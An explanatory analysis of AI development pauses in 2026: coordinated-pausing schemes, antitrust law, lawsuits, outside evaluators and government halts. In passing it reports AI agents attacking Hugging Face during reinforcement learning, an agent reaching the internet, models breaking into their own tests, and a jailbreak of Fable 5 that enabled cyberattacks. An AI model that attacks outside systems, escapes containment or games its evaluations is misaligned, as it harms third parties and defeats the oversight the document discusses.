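Eight is a small number. If each opportunity had the same independent probability $p$ of leading a rival to join, the chance of seeing nobody join would be

$$(1 - p)^8,$$

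which stays above 5% as long as $p$ is below about 31%. The record therefore counts against the idea that labs usually match one another's pauses, but it is compatible with a rival joining almost one time in three. The true uncertainty is larger, because the eight cases were not independent.

OpenAI also made its halts hard to join. When it announced the two-week RL pause on 18 August, it described the pause in the past tense. Its September announcement came six days before the restart, so a competitor would have had less than a week to learn of the halt, decide what to match and stop its own training. OpenAI did not ask anyone to join. These months are therefore weak evidence of how rivals would respond to a long pause announced in advance.

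OpenAI's accident may still have affected Anthropic indirectly. Anthropic reviewed its old tests in the weeks around the Hugging Face disclosure, found break-ins by its own models and then halted some of its work. The timing is consistent with the news from OpenAI having prompted the review, but doesn't prove it. If it did, an incident at one lab led to a partial halt at another by making it look for the same fault in its own systems. A warning shot that works this way would most affect labs that keep good records and are willing to search them.

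The pretraining delay is harder to connect to what happened at OpenAI. Amodei denied that any incident caused it, and Anthropic's plans for those weeks partly support him. A lab reacting to the Hugging Face attack would mainly want to contain and monitor its own agents. Anthropic instead planned to work on alignment and on protecting its weights from theft by outsiders, which is a different danger. Alignment work is closer to what went wrong at OpenAI, so the attack could have contributed to that part of the decision.

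RogerDearnaley, a commenter under StanislavKrym's post, suggested that Anthropic could delay without losing much ground to its competitors. He argued that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its safety problems that autumn, and that Chinese companies had begun to fall behind because American labs had made it harder to train on their models' outputs. If he is right that this was part of why Anthropic stopped, it was responding to a rival's pause, even though the two companies had no agreement. This is a guess about Anthropic's motives, and it may overstate how much time OpenAI lost. OpenAI's two RL halts add up to 25 days at most, although its largest run waited longer, while Anthropic's delay is at least 42 days.

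Anthropic has a financial reason to want its rivals to be careful. It warned investors in its S-1 that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. In the two-lab game, this harm adds to the loss $L$ that a lab suffers whoever causes the disaster. But a pause by Anthropic would reduce the risk only if it made rivals more careful or prevented an accident at Anthropic itself.

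### Security, commerce or the share listing?

The labs' own incidents adequately explain most of the halts. OpenAI stopped RL after its agents attacked Hugging Face and again after an agent reached the internet, and it used each pause to repair the systems that had failed. Anthropic halted the kind of test that had gone wrong. For the most part, both companies stopped only what they could not safely run at the time and continued with the rest.

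Ordinary delays were as long as the safety halts. Google's two-month delay for weak performance exceeded the minimum length of Anthropic's pretraining delay and both of OpenAI's RL halts. Anthropic had also held a model back before the summer's incidents. In an October post quoted by Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that the company had kept Mythos from release between February and June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A delay of a month or two after an accident therefore does not by itself show that the accident caused it.

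Anthropic's pretraining delay may also have been commercial. Money was not the obstacle, since the company had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He also notes that its revenue growth had slowed to 45% in the third quarter, when some users disliked its new models and OpenAI's Astra impressed people. A company in that position would normally want its next model sooner, which makes a voluntary delay a bigger sacrifice and somewhat more credible. But it might also want a few more weeks to improve its plans for that model, or need the chips for something else. The public evidence does not rule out either possibility.

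Anthropic's share listing has attracted the most suspicion. The company filed its S-1 publicly on 26 October, began trading on 19 November and used Amodei's essay to announce the delay 11 days later. The blog Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic presented the same fact to two audiences, first as a risk to disclose to investors and then as proof of leadership on safety. Shares rose about 7% on the morning the essay came out, but the blog concedes that the rise is hard to interpret, because the stock was joining a set of global indexes that day and index funds had to buy it.

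The listing is a better explanation for how Anthropic presented the delay than for the delay itself. The company is unlikely to have invented the delay for publicity in late November, because it had disclosed it a month earlier in the risk section of a filing, next to a warning that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Mowshowitz thought that in the S-1 Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and he took the filing to mean that the company would not pace development on its own. After the listing, Anthropic had more freedom to emphasise what it had given up.

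His reading also shows that the delay is small compared with what pacing might require. Anthropic was willing to lose weeks without waiting for its rivals to do the same, but it told investors that it would lose to those rivals unless it used AI to speed up its own research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomed the essay but argued that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown.

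### Who can check the dates?

The critics' best point is that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the delay. As Tech Trenches puts it, no outsider saw the original November date, and none will see the day pretraining begins. Anthropic also decides when its security and alignment work is good enough. The same problem affects its 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research, because safety work is exempt and the company decides which projects count as safety.

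The S-1 makes an outright invention less likely, because a false statement in a share prospectus can lead to legal penalties. For that reason, even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something. But the filing described a recent decision to delay pretraining "for more than a month", and a company could truthfully say that after setting an unrealistic start date and then postponing it.

The dates of OpenAI's halts also come mainly from the company's own statements. METR and Redwood had more access than any rival, and even they had not verified the repairs that OpenAI reported. A competitor that wanted to match a halt would have had to rely on OpenAI's account of when it stopped and why it was safe to resume.

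Reputation may provide some assurance that a lab would not fake a pause. Afterimage, another commenter under StanislavKrym's post, did not expect Amodei to fake one now, because he would lose trust for a very small gain. Afterimage made an exception for the last few months before superintelligence, when cheating could decide the race.

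## Could competing labs agree to pause, and would it be legal?

OpenAI twice announced a halt in 2026, and no rival publicly joined it. None had agreed beforehand to do so, although the policy researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had published a detailed plan for such an agreement, *Coordinated Pausing*, in 2023. Under their plan, labs would agree in advance on the conditions for stopping and restarting, but this could break American competition law.

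### How coordinated pausing would work

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes the scheme's five steps:

1. Developers have their frontier models tested for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
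3. The other developers receive notice of the failure. They pause work on their own similar models and hold back related research too.
4. During the halt, researchers study the dangerous capability and developers put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only when they have met certain safety thresholds.

In August 2026, OpenAI found that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra. Under an agreement to pause, this might have counted as a failed test. OpenAI would then have stopped training Astra altogether, and Anthropic, Google and any other participants would have paused work on similar models. OpenAI actually restricted only some of its internal work.

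Because a test triggers the halt, the labs could stop before anyone was harmed, and they would not have to argue about who caused an accident. But a test detects only the dangers its designers thought of. The test OpenAI was running in July measured hacking skill, not whether the agents would attack an outside company. A scheme meant to respond to warning shots would need to treat incidents as triggers too.

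False alarms would also cost more. Suppose that five labs each run four tests a year, and that each test has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a dangerous capability. A lab that paused only for its own failures would have about a 19% chance of stopping needlessly in a given year. If every failure stopped all five labs, the chance of at least one needless joint halt would be

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

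The labs would then be tempted to make the tests easier, or to define "similar models" so narrowly that a rival's failure rarely affected their own work.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in what obliges a lab to stop. Felstead assesses the legal risk of each.

| Version | What obliges a lab to stop | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure only | Little |
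| Pausing agreement | A contract among the labs | Considerable |
| Mutual auditor | Each lab's contract with the same auditor, which includes a promise to stop if another lab's model fails | Easier to defend, but still a risk |
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None for complying |

Without a law, a contract would give each lab the best reason to expect the others to stop, but it is also the kind of agreement a court is most likely to find illegal. Felstead points out that the commitments, notices, checks and penalties that make a pause work also prove that competitors had an agreement. Alaga and Schuett thought their scheme was promising but named practical and legal obstacles, above all antitrust law.

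Anthropic has come closest to offering such a deal. In an essay on recursive self-improvement, which Felstead discussed in June 2026, it wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". It wanted well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with rules for what starts and ends the pause and who decides. This is what a player in an assurance game would say. However, "expect" is weaker than a promise, and by November Amodei was calling a pause infeasible and undesirable.

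### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements, so a lab that decides alone to stop does not break it. A lab that sees a rival stop and independently decides to follow is probably safe too. Felstead cites *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) for the principle that parallel behaviour by competitors is not enough to prove a conspiracy. The halt in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, in which labs visibly stop one after another, could therefore be legal.

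If labs agree to stop, a court would judge the agreement by one of two standards. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, as illegal *per se*, regardless of the reasons for them. They judge most others under the *rule of reason*, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. The law firm Holland & Knight expects the choice of standard to decide the outcome for an agreement on the pace of AI.

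A joint pause looks like a restriction on output, because competitors promise one another not to develop or sell something. The labs' lawyers would have to persuade the court to apply the rule of reason instead of the *per se* rule. The Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), because teams cannot play one another without common rules, but it still struck down the limits. AI labs would struggle to use this argument, since each can build a model without its rivals' consent. They might do better to argue that courts have little experience of safety pauses, which Felstead gives as another possible reason to avoid the *per se* rule. He thinks an independent auditor and objective tests would strengthen their case.

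A pause might be illegal even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". In the Court's view, Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, so competitors could not defend an agreement by showing that competition was harmful. The Court added that exceptions for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Act.

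The labs would be making almost the same argument as the engineers. Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient with AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. The point about third parties is weak, because a badly designed bridge can also kill people who never hired an engineer. The scale of the possible harm is a better distinction, but no court seems to have accepted it.

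In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers and their trade association of agreeing to hold back competition in developing and fitting pollution controls. The companies settled that year through a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept, without admitting guilt. The case shows that officials can treat an agreement about the pace of innovation, and not just one about prices, as a restraint of trade. It is less useful for predicting how a court would judge an AI pause, because the settlement left the arguments untested. The carmakers were also accused of delaying a protective measure, whereas the labs would be delaying a product until protective measures were ready.

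The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 protects some kinds of cooperation between companies. Courts judge joint research by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the authorities can limit any damages to the actual loss rather than triple that amount. Labs could probably use the Act to design safety tests together. But it does not cover agreements that restrict the marketing or supply of a participant's products, so a pause would probably fall outside it. Felstead proposes an amendment to protect pauses that are transparent, limited in time and open to review.

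Another template is a 2015 law that lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for risks from frontier models, which would protect the exchange of "information or assistance". That wording would clearly cover a lab that warned its rivals of a failed test, but would less clearly cover a joint halt in response.

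### The lawsuit over the slowdown

The first legal challenge came before any lab had signed an agreement to pause. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay on pacing, four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California. They are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, on behalf of everyone in the country who pays for the companies' chatbots. They want triple damages, an order to stop the alleged coordination and a jury trial, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

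The plaintiffs argue that Amodei publicly proposed a slowdown and that Altman, Musk and Hassabis accepted it the same day. They say subscribers get less for their money if the models improve more slowly. They also trace the coordination back to the employees' July statement, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. But they argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

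The plaintiffs have produced no internal documents or confidential witnesses, so their case rests on public statements and press reports. They emphasize three statements that they say show the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. Amodei wrote that certain safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

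Lehane's statement is probably the plaintiffs' best evidence, because it describes contact between the companies. But working together on safety is not the same as agreeing to slow down, and praising an essay is not obviously a promise. Altman's firmest commitment was to admit outside evaluators, which does not restrict any company's output. Musk said research was unlikely to slow, and Anthropic and Google released new models in the following weeks. The plaintiffs could therefore find it hard to show that subscribers lost anything. As of early December 2026, the court does not seem to have ruled on the claims.

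The labs might be able to afford the damages even if the consumers won. Suppose 50 million people pay $20 a month, and a six-month slowdown made their subscriptions 5% less valuable. Each would have lost $6, for a total of $300 million, which the court would triple to $900 million. That is less than 1% of what Anthropic alone had on hand in October. An order against further cooperation could matter more, as could claims by business customers, who spend far more than $20 a month. State attorneys general could also sue, whatever the federal authorities decided.

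The suit could also discourage executives from speaking openly. A chief executive who says "we will stop if you do" gives rivals the assurance they need, but a plaintiff can call the statement an offer and a rival's friendly reply an acceptance. A lab takes less legal risk if it announces its own halt without mentioning anyone else's, but that gives rivals less reason to join.

### Asking Washington for permission

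Amodei proposed that the government mediate talks between the labs, or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before it began "the work of providing this confidence". They may disagree less than it seems. A lab can build confidence on its own by letting evaluators in, whereas Amodei also wanted companies to agree on limits to progress, which carries much more legal risk. A waiver for conversations might not cover such an agreement.

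Congress could settle the matter under American law, but it does not look ready to. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican critic of the labs, told a Senate hearing that there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption, Huamani reports. President Trump has rejected calls for regulation. An American exemption would also not change competition law in other countries, a problem that *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) raised years before the labs began to talk about pacing.

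In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal antitrust law, withdrew their 2000 guidelines on how they would judge collaborations between competitors. The guidelines had included safety zones for collaborators with no more than 20% of a market, and for joint research that left at least three independent rivals. Felstead doubts that these safety zones would have helped the frontier labs. A pause needs nearly all the labs to take part, and the zones did not cover collaborations that broad.

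The two agencies have since opened a joint public inquiry into collaboration among competitors, and several submissions have asked them to protect work on AI safety. Neither agency seems to have said whether it would challenge a pause. The labs could ask the Justice Department, which reviews proposed collaborations and tells companies how it may respond. A favourable answer would reduce the risk of a federal case but would not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

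The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sounds unsympathetic. According to AI Central, a newsletter critical of the labs, he has described their safety campaign as a way to shut out competitors by raising compliance costs. The FTC is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs over how they contain their models and disclose incidents, but not over the alleged pact.

### Would a pause protect the leading companies?

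Ferguson's suspicion is common. AI Central supports it by citing the voluntary accord on safety controls that six technology companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord calls for companies to monitor their models, run an internal verification team, hire an outside auditor and give a board committee oversight. The leading labs already do most of this, while a smaller company would have to build it from scratch. If Congress later turned the accord into law, the signatories would have written rules they already met. Alberto reports that the *Global Times* made a similar charge of "regulatory monopolies" when it attacked Amodei's plan.

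This argument works better against safety paperwork than against a pause. Auditing costs burden small companies most, whereas a halt to frontier training stops the leaders and gives everyone else time to catch up. An incumbent that cared only about its market position would therefore ask for audits and oppose a pause.

But a joint pause can be profitable for another reason. Suppose each lab earns 10 a month from its existing models and spends 7 on developing the next one, because it would lose customers if only its rivals improved. If all the labs stop development together, sales may hardly change at first, and each lab's monthly profit would then rise from 3 to 10. Antitrust law exists partly to prevent such gains, and the labs would make them even if their fears were sincere. The labs could answer the charge that they paused for profit by spending the savings on safety work and letting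 outsiders check their accounts.

Amodei has offered other answers. Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly asked legislators to exempt smaller companies that are not working at the frontier. In his November essay, quoted by Mowshowitz, he wrote that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability, and that nobody should trust self-regulation by big technology companies as a complete solution. A company seeking legal protection would probably have asked for protection from liability. Trump made nearly the opposite accusation to Ferguson's, that strong regulation would drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

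The terms of a pause seem to matter more than the executives' motives, which remain unclear, because a pause that suits the leading labs could still reduce the danger. A pause would be harder to abuse if it bound only the most capable labs and ended on a date or after a test set by someone else.

### Checking that a rival has stopped

If the labs avoid an agreement and stop one by one, each still needs to know that the others have stopped. Amodei wrote that embedded evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated training practices, as quoted in The Indian Express. During a pause, they could look for training runs on the company's computers, compare the halt with earlier plans to see whether it delayed anything, and find out how the spare chips were used. Holland & Knight points out that a company can admit evaluators without coordinating with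 its competitors, so this step avoids the main antitrust problem.

Anthropic has gone furthest. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, by 15 October six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can demand narrow redactions, but METR may publicly object. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, has the lowest of three levels of access and needs approval to publish.

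These rules might let METR confirm a pause but prevent it from showing the evidence. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic regards details of its training and computing power as trade secrets, and these are the details a rival would want to see. It adds that the evaluators work apart from their METR colleagues, even those with other projects at Anthropic. A competitor would therefore have to rely on a short public statement that training had stopped. That statement could be enough if the competitor trusted METR, and it would reveal little that Anthropic needs to keep secret.

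OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with the research groups METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. They can see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, but only as each assessment requires. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they get less than the employee-level access Altman promised in September. Apollo's six-person team will stay for four months and study whether models might secretly work against their developers. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, although it can say when OpenAI has refused. This arrangement would be of little use for checking a six-month halt, because Apollo would leave before the end and is not there to examine a pause.

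How reliable would a check have to be? In the two-lab game with a lead worth 30, a lab should stop only if it is more than five-sixths (83.3%) sure that its rival will stop too. Suppose it starts out 50% sure. Suppose also that evaluators would confirm 95% of real halts, but would wrongly confirm 20% of false ones, perhaps because the company had moved the work to computers they could not see. A favourable report would raise the lab's confidence to

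$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.20} \approx 82.6\%,$$

which is just too low. If the evaluators wrongly confirmed only 10% of false halts, the figure would be about 90% and the lab would stop. With a lead worth 10, it would need to be only one-sixth sure and could stop without any report. Verification therefore matters most when the labs have the most to gain by cheating.

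Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information for a report in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR is now working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes it the nearest thing to Alaga and Schuett's mutual auditor. However, neither company has promised to stop if METR finds a problem at the other.

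The labs also choose who evaluates them, which weakens the assurance a rival can take from a favourable report. And there may not be enough evaluators to go round. Five labs with six evaluators each would need 30 people who understand frontier training and do not work for a competitor. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that her organisation is struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

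## How does a government-enforced moratorium differ?

A lab that reads and believes METR's report on a rival can still carry on. A government can order every lab in its territory to stop, and can punish any that doesn't. Governments have rarely used this power on AI companies. The two clearest cases are Italy's order against ChatGPT in 2023 and America's order against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Both orders took a finished product away from users and left the company free to train its next model.

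### ChatGPT in Italy

On 30 March 2023, eight days after the date of the open letter, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy within about a day.

The authority could have fined OpenAI up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. In April it published its conditions for restoring the service, which included a clear explanation of how OpenAI used people's data and a way for them to object. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, about four weeks after the order.

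The order had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, but it shows that a company and its users can respond differently to a ban. OpenAI obeyed at once, while many Italians looked for a way around the block. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban, then recovered. Use of tools for evading internet blocks rose at the same time. Other European regulators set up a joint task force but did not block ChatGPT in their own countries.

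### Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

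The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Rozenshtein (2026) gives both sides' accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both sides had broken through Fable's safeguards and could use it as a cyber weapon. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the safeguards or withdraw the model, and issued the order only after the company refused. Anthropic replied that the technique had found a few minor software flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

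If Sacks is right, Anthropic declined to pause when the government asked and then stopped within hours of an order.

Commerce let some American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again in late June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Neither side described in detail the technical changes behind the decision, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). But Anthropic said it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported behaviour more than 99% of the time, according to The Coffman Chronicle's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 Access After Trump Administration Drops AI Controls*. The halt therefore seems to have led to at least one safety improvement.

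The order named only one company, but the government also asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 that month to "a small group of trusted partners". OpenAI complied but warned that such oversight should not become permanent, NDTV Profit reports. Within about two weeks, the government had restricted releases at two leading labs, something no lab's own pause did later that year. OpenAI still launched a new model while its competitor's best models were offline or barely available.

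The government's response to the attack on Hugging Face a month later was much milder. No federal agency seems to have ordered OpenAI to stop anything. A rival can't predict when Washington will step in just by looking at how serious an incident is.

### Seven differences

| | Voluntary pause | State halt |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | The lab, and any rival that chooses to join | Every company the order or law names, as far as the government's power extends |
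| What triggers it | Anything that worries the lab's leaders | A legal ground, such as a privacy violation or a threat to national security |
| Speed of onset | Hours or days | Hours for an emergency order, but months or years for a new law |
| Detection of breaches | Mostly the lab's own account, perhaps with invited evaluators | Inspections and demands for documents, where the law allows them |
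| Penalties | Loss of reputation | Fines, loss of a market and sometimes prison |
| Who ends it | The lab | An agency, a court or the legislature |
| Appeal to the courts | None needed, because the lab can simply resume | The lab can ask a court to suspend or overturn the halt |

The penalties do the most to change a lab's decision. In the two-lab game, suppose that a government fines any lab that continues an amount $F$ and catches a violation with probability $d$. A lab then prefers to stop, even if its rival carries on, when

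$$(p - q)L + dF > v.$$

Before the warning shot in that example, the lead was worth 10 and stopping alone saved a lab only 2, so both labs kept racing. An expected fine of more than 8 would make both stop. A fine of just over 10 would be enough if the government caught four violations in five, but it would have to exceed 40 if the government caught only one in five. Neither lab would need to trust the other or believe that the danger had grown.

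Violations were easy to catch in the two real cases, because anyone could open the website and see whether the model was available. A ban on training would be much harder to police. The government would need to know where the large clusters of chips were and what they were used for, and a company could describe a banned training run as ordinary research.

Each government decided when its halt ended. Italy published its conditions for lifting the halt, but the Commerce Department did not, so Anthropic had no written test to pass and a competitor couldn't estimate how long Fable would be unavailable. During a voluntary pause, rivals are similarly uncertain about the lab's intentions.

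The right to go to court may not help much when a halt is short. Commerce withdrew the Fable order a week after a legal technology company sued over it, apparently before any court had ruled. Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply chain risk, took much longer. An appeals court refused to suspend the label, while another federal judge suspended it, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

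### What existing law can stop

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can demand that a company reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn from the European market. It can fine a company that defies such a demand up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the company can challenge the fine in the EU's courts.

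But the Act exempts research and development done before a model goes on the market. A lab could therefore withdraw a model from Europe and keep training its successor. The fine might also be too small to deter it. For a company with $60 billion in annual revenue, a 3% fine is $1.8 billion, which could be much less than the value of a lead over its rivals.

European privacy law comes a little closer to restricting AI training. In 2024 the Irish data protection authority persuaded Meta to postpone training on Europeans' public posts, and Meta began that training the following year. During the delay, Meta could still train on other data.

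China's rules have the same gap as Europe's. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The rules do not apply to companies that develop such systems without offering them to the public.

The Fable order showed how far American officials were prepared to stretch export law. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which requires a single company to get a licence for something it could previously do without one. The department had often used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

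Export controls cover sending technology abroad or releasing it to a foreigner at home. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that using a chatbot counts as either, because the user never sees the model's weights or source code. The government could reply that a foreign developer can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers. But the regulations do not treat finished software as released technology just because someone might, with great effort, work out its source code. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied to foreigners from every country.

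Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) gives another reason the order might have failed in court. Commerce issued it without a formal test or agreed threshold, and so in effect invented a new power to regulate AI.

Export law could affect training only indirectly. Rozenshtein points out that a control on model weights would apply to employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. Frontier labs depend on foreign researchers, so losing them could slow a lab badly, but the remaining staff could continue training.

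Emergency powers do not clearly give a US president the authority to impose a moratorium. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block many dealings in which foreigners have an interest, but it would mostly not cover an American company training a model at home with American staff. It also exempts "informational materials", which might include a chatbot's answers. The Defense Production Act lets a president direct scarce resources to national defence. In theory, he could use it to redirect computing power away from a training run, but no president seems to have tried.

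California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI. California's SB 53 is already in force, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes all three as transparency laws, which make companies disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. They don't give the states a general power to stop a company from training or releasing a model.

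| Existing power | Training | Release or use |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | Yes, within the EU |
| European privacy law | Only the use of personal data | Yes, if the service breaks privacy rules |
| China's 2023 rules | No | Yes, for services offered to the public |
| US export controls | Only indirectly, through foreign staff | Foreigners' access, on a disputed legal basis |
| US emergency economic powers | Probably not for domestic work | Perhaps some foreign access |
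| Defense Production Act | Untested | No clear power |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | No | No |

### Asking a judge to stop training

Some plaintiffs want courts to do what these laws do not. On 28 September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state judge to bar OpenAI from developing any new AI model without independent safeguards and approval. He relied heavily on the company's warnings. OpenAI's leaders had said governments needed to act, and his lawyers said these leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast", according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026).

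The order Florida's attorney general has requested against OpenAI would last as long as the case does. But the consumer protection law behind the request provides for injunctions effective "throughout the state", according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI*. OpenAI could therefore do its training elsewhere. The company said it wanted rules for the whole industry, not for one firm.

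In October, eight more states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others. They also want a court order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

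On 12 November, four campaign groups, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, followed with a broader suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They argue that developing AI that nobody can control is an unfair business practice under California law and creates a public nuisance. They have asked for an immediate ban on developing or deploying anything more capable than each company's best current model (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*).

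This would be the closest thing to a moratorium on frontier AI development in the United States. It would also give each company a different limit on capability, so companies that were behind could not legally catch up with the leader. The judge would have to decide how to measure capability, which the labs have not agreed on.

The groups' evidence includes an August post in which OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". Like the consumers' suit over the slowdown, this suit gives labs a reason to say less in public, in this case about their own accidents.

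### Proposals for new laws

In June 2026 Amodei wanted governments to be able to block the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic's proposal would have applied to developers that used more than $10^{25}$ computing operations to train a model and either earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. By 30 November he wanted the power to cover training too. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises his five principles for a law:

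1. Companies assess a frontier model's risks when training starts, when staff begin to use it and when it goes on general release. They also disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency, or a third party it authorises, tests and audits models. If the risk to society is unacceptable, the authorities can block general release, training or internal use through a clear procedure.
3. Independent evaluators get access similar to an employee's.
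4. A company waits about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. The agency can extend the wait.
5. Safety standards rise with capability, and the authorities can block the training or deployment of a model that falls short.

This system is permanent, but it halts only companies that don't meet the standards. The fourth principle, however, imposes a delay on everyone. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

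The proposed wait's strength depends on how much each round of self-improvement achieves. A wait of $w$ days allows at most $365/w$ rounds a year. Suppose each round makes research 1.5 times as fast. A 90-day wait allows about four rounds, which would make research about 5 times as fast by the end of the year. A 60-day wait allows six rounds, which would make it about 11 times as fast. Anthropic's own 14-day wait allows 26 rounds, which would make it about 38,000 times as fast, although chip shortages and slow experiments would surely limit the speedup long before that. The proposed wait is therefore far stronger than Anthropic's, but it limits only the number of rounds. If each round tripled the speed of research, even a 90-day wait would allow research to become 81 times as fast in a year.

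Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, similarly said that nothing Amodei proposed would prevent a dramatic acceleration. Common Dreams, which quotes him, also reports an objection from Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project. They argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a future model will be, so regulators who judged models one at a time might officially approve dangerous work.

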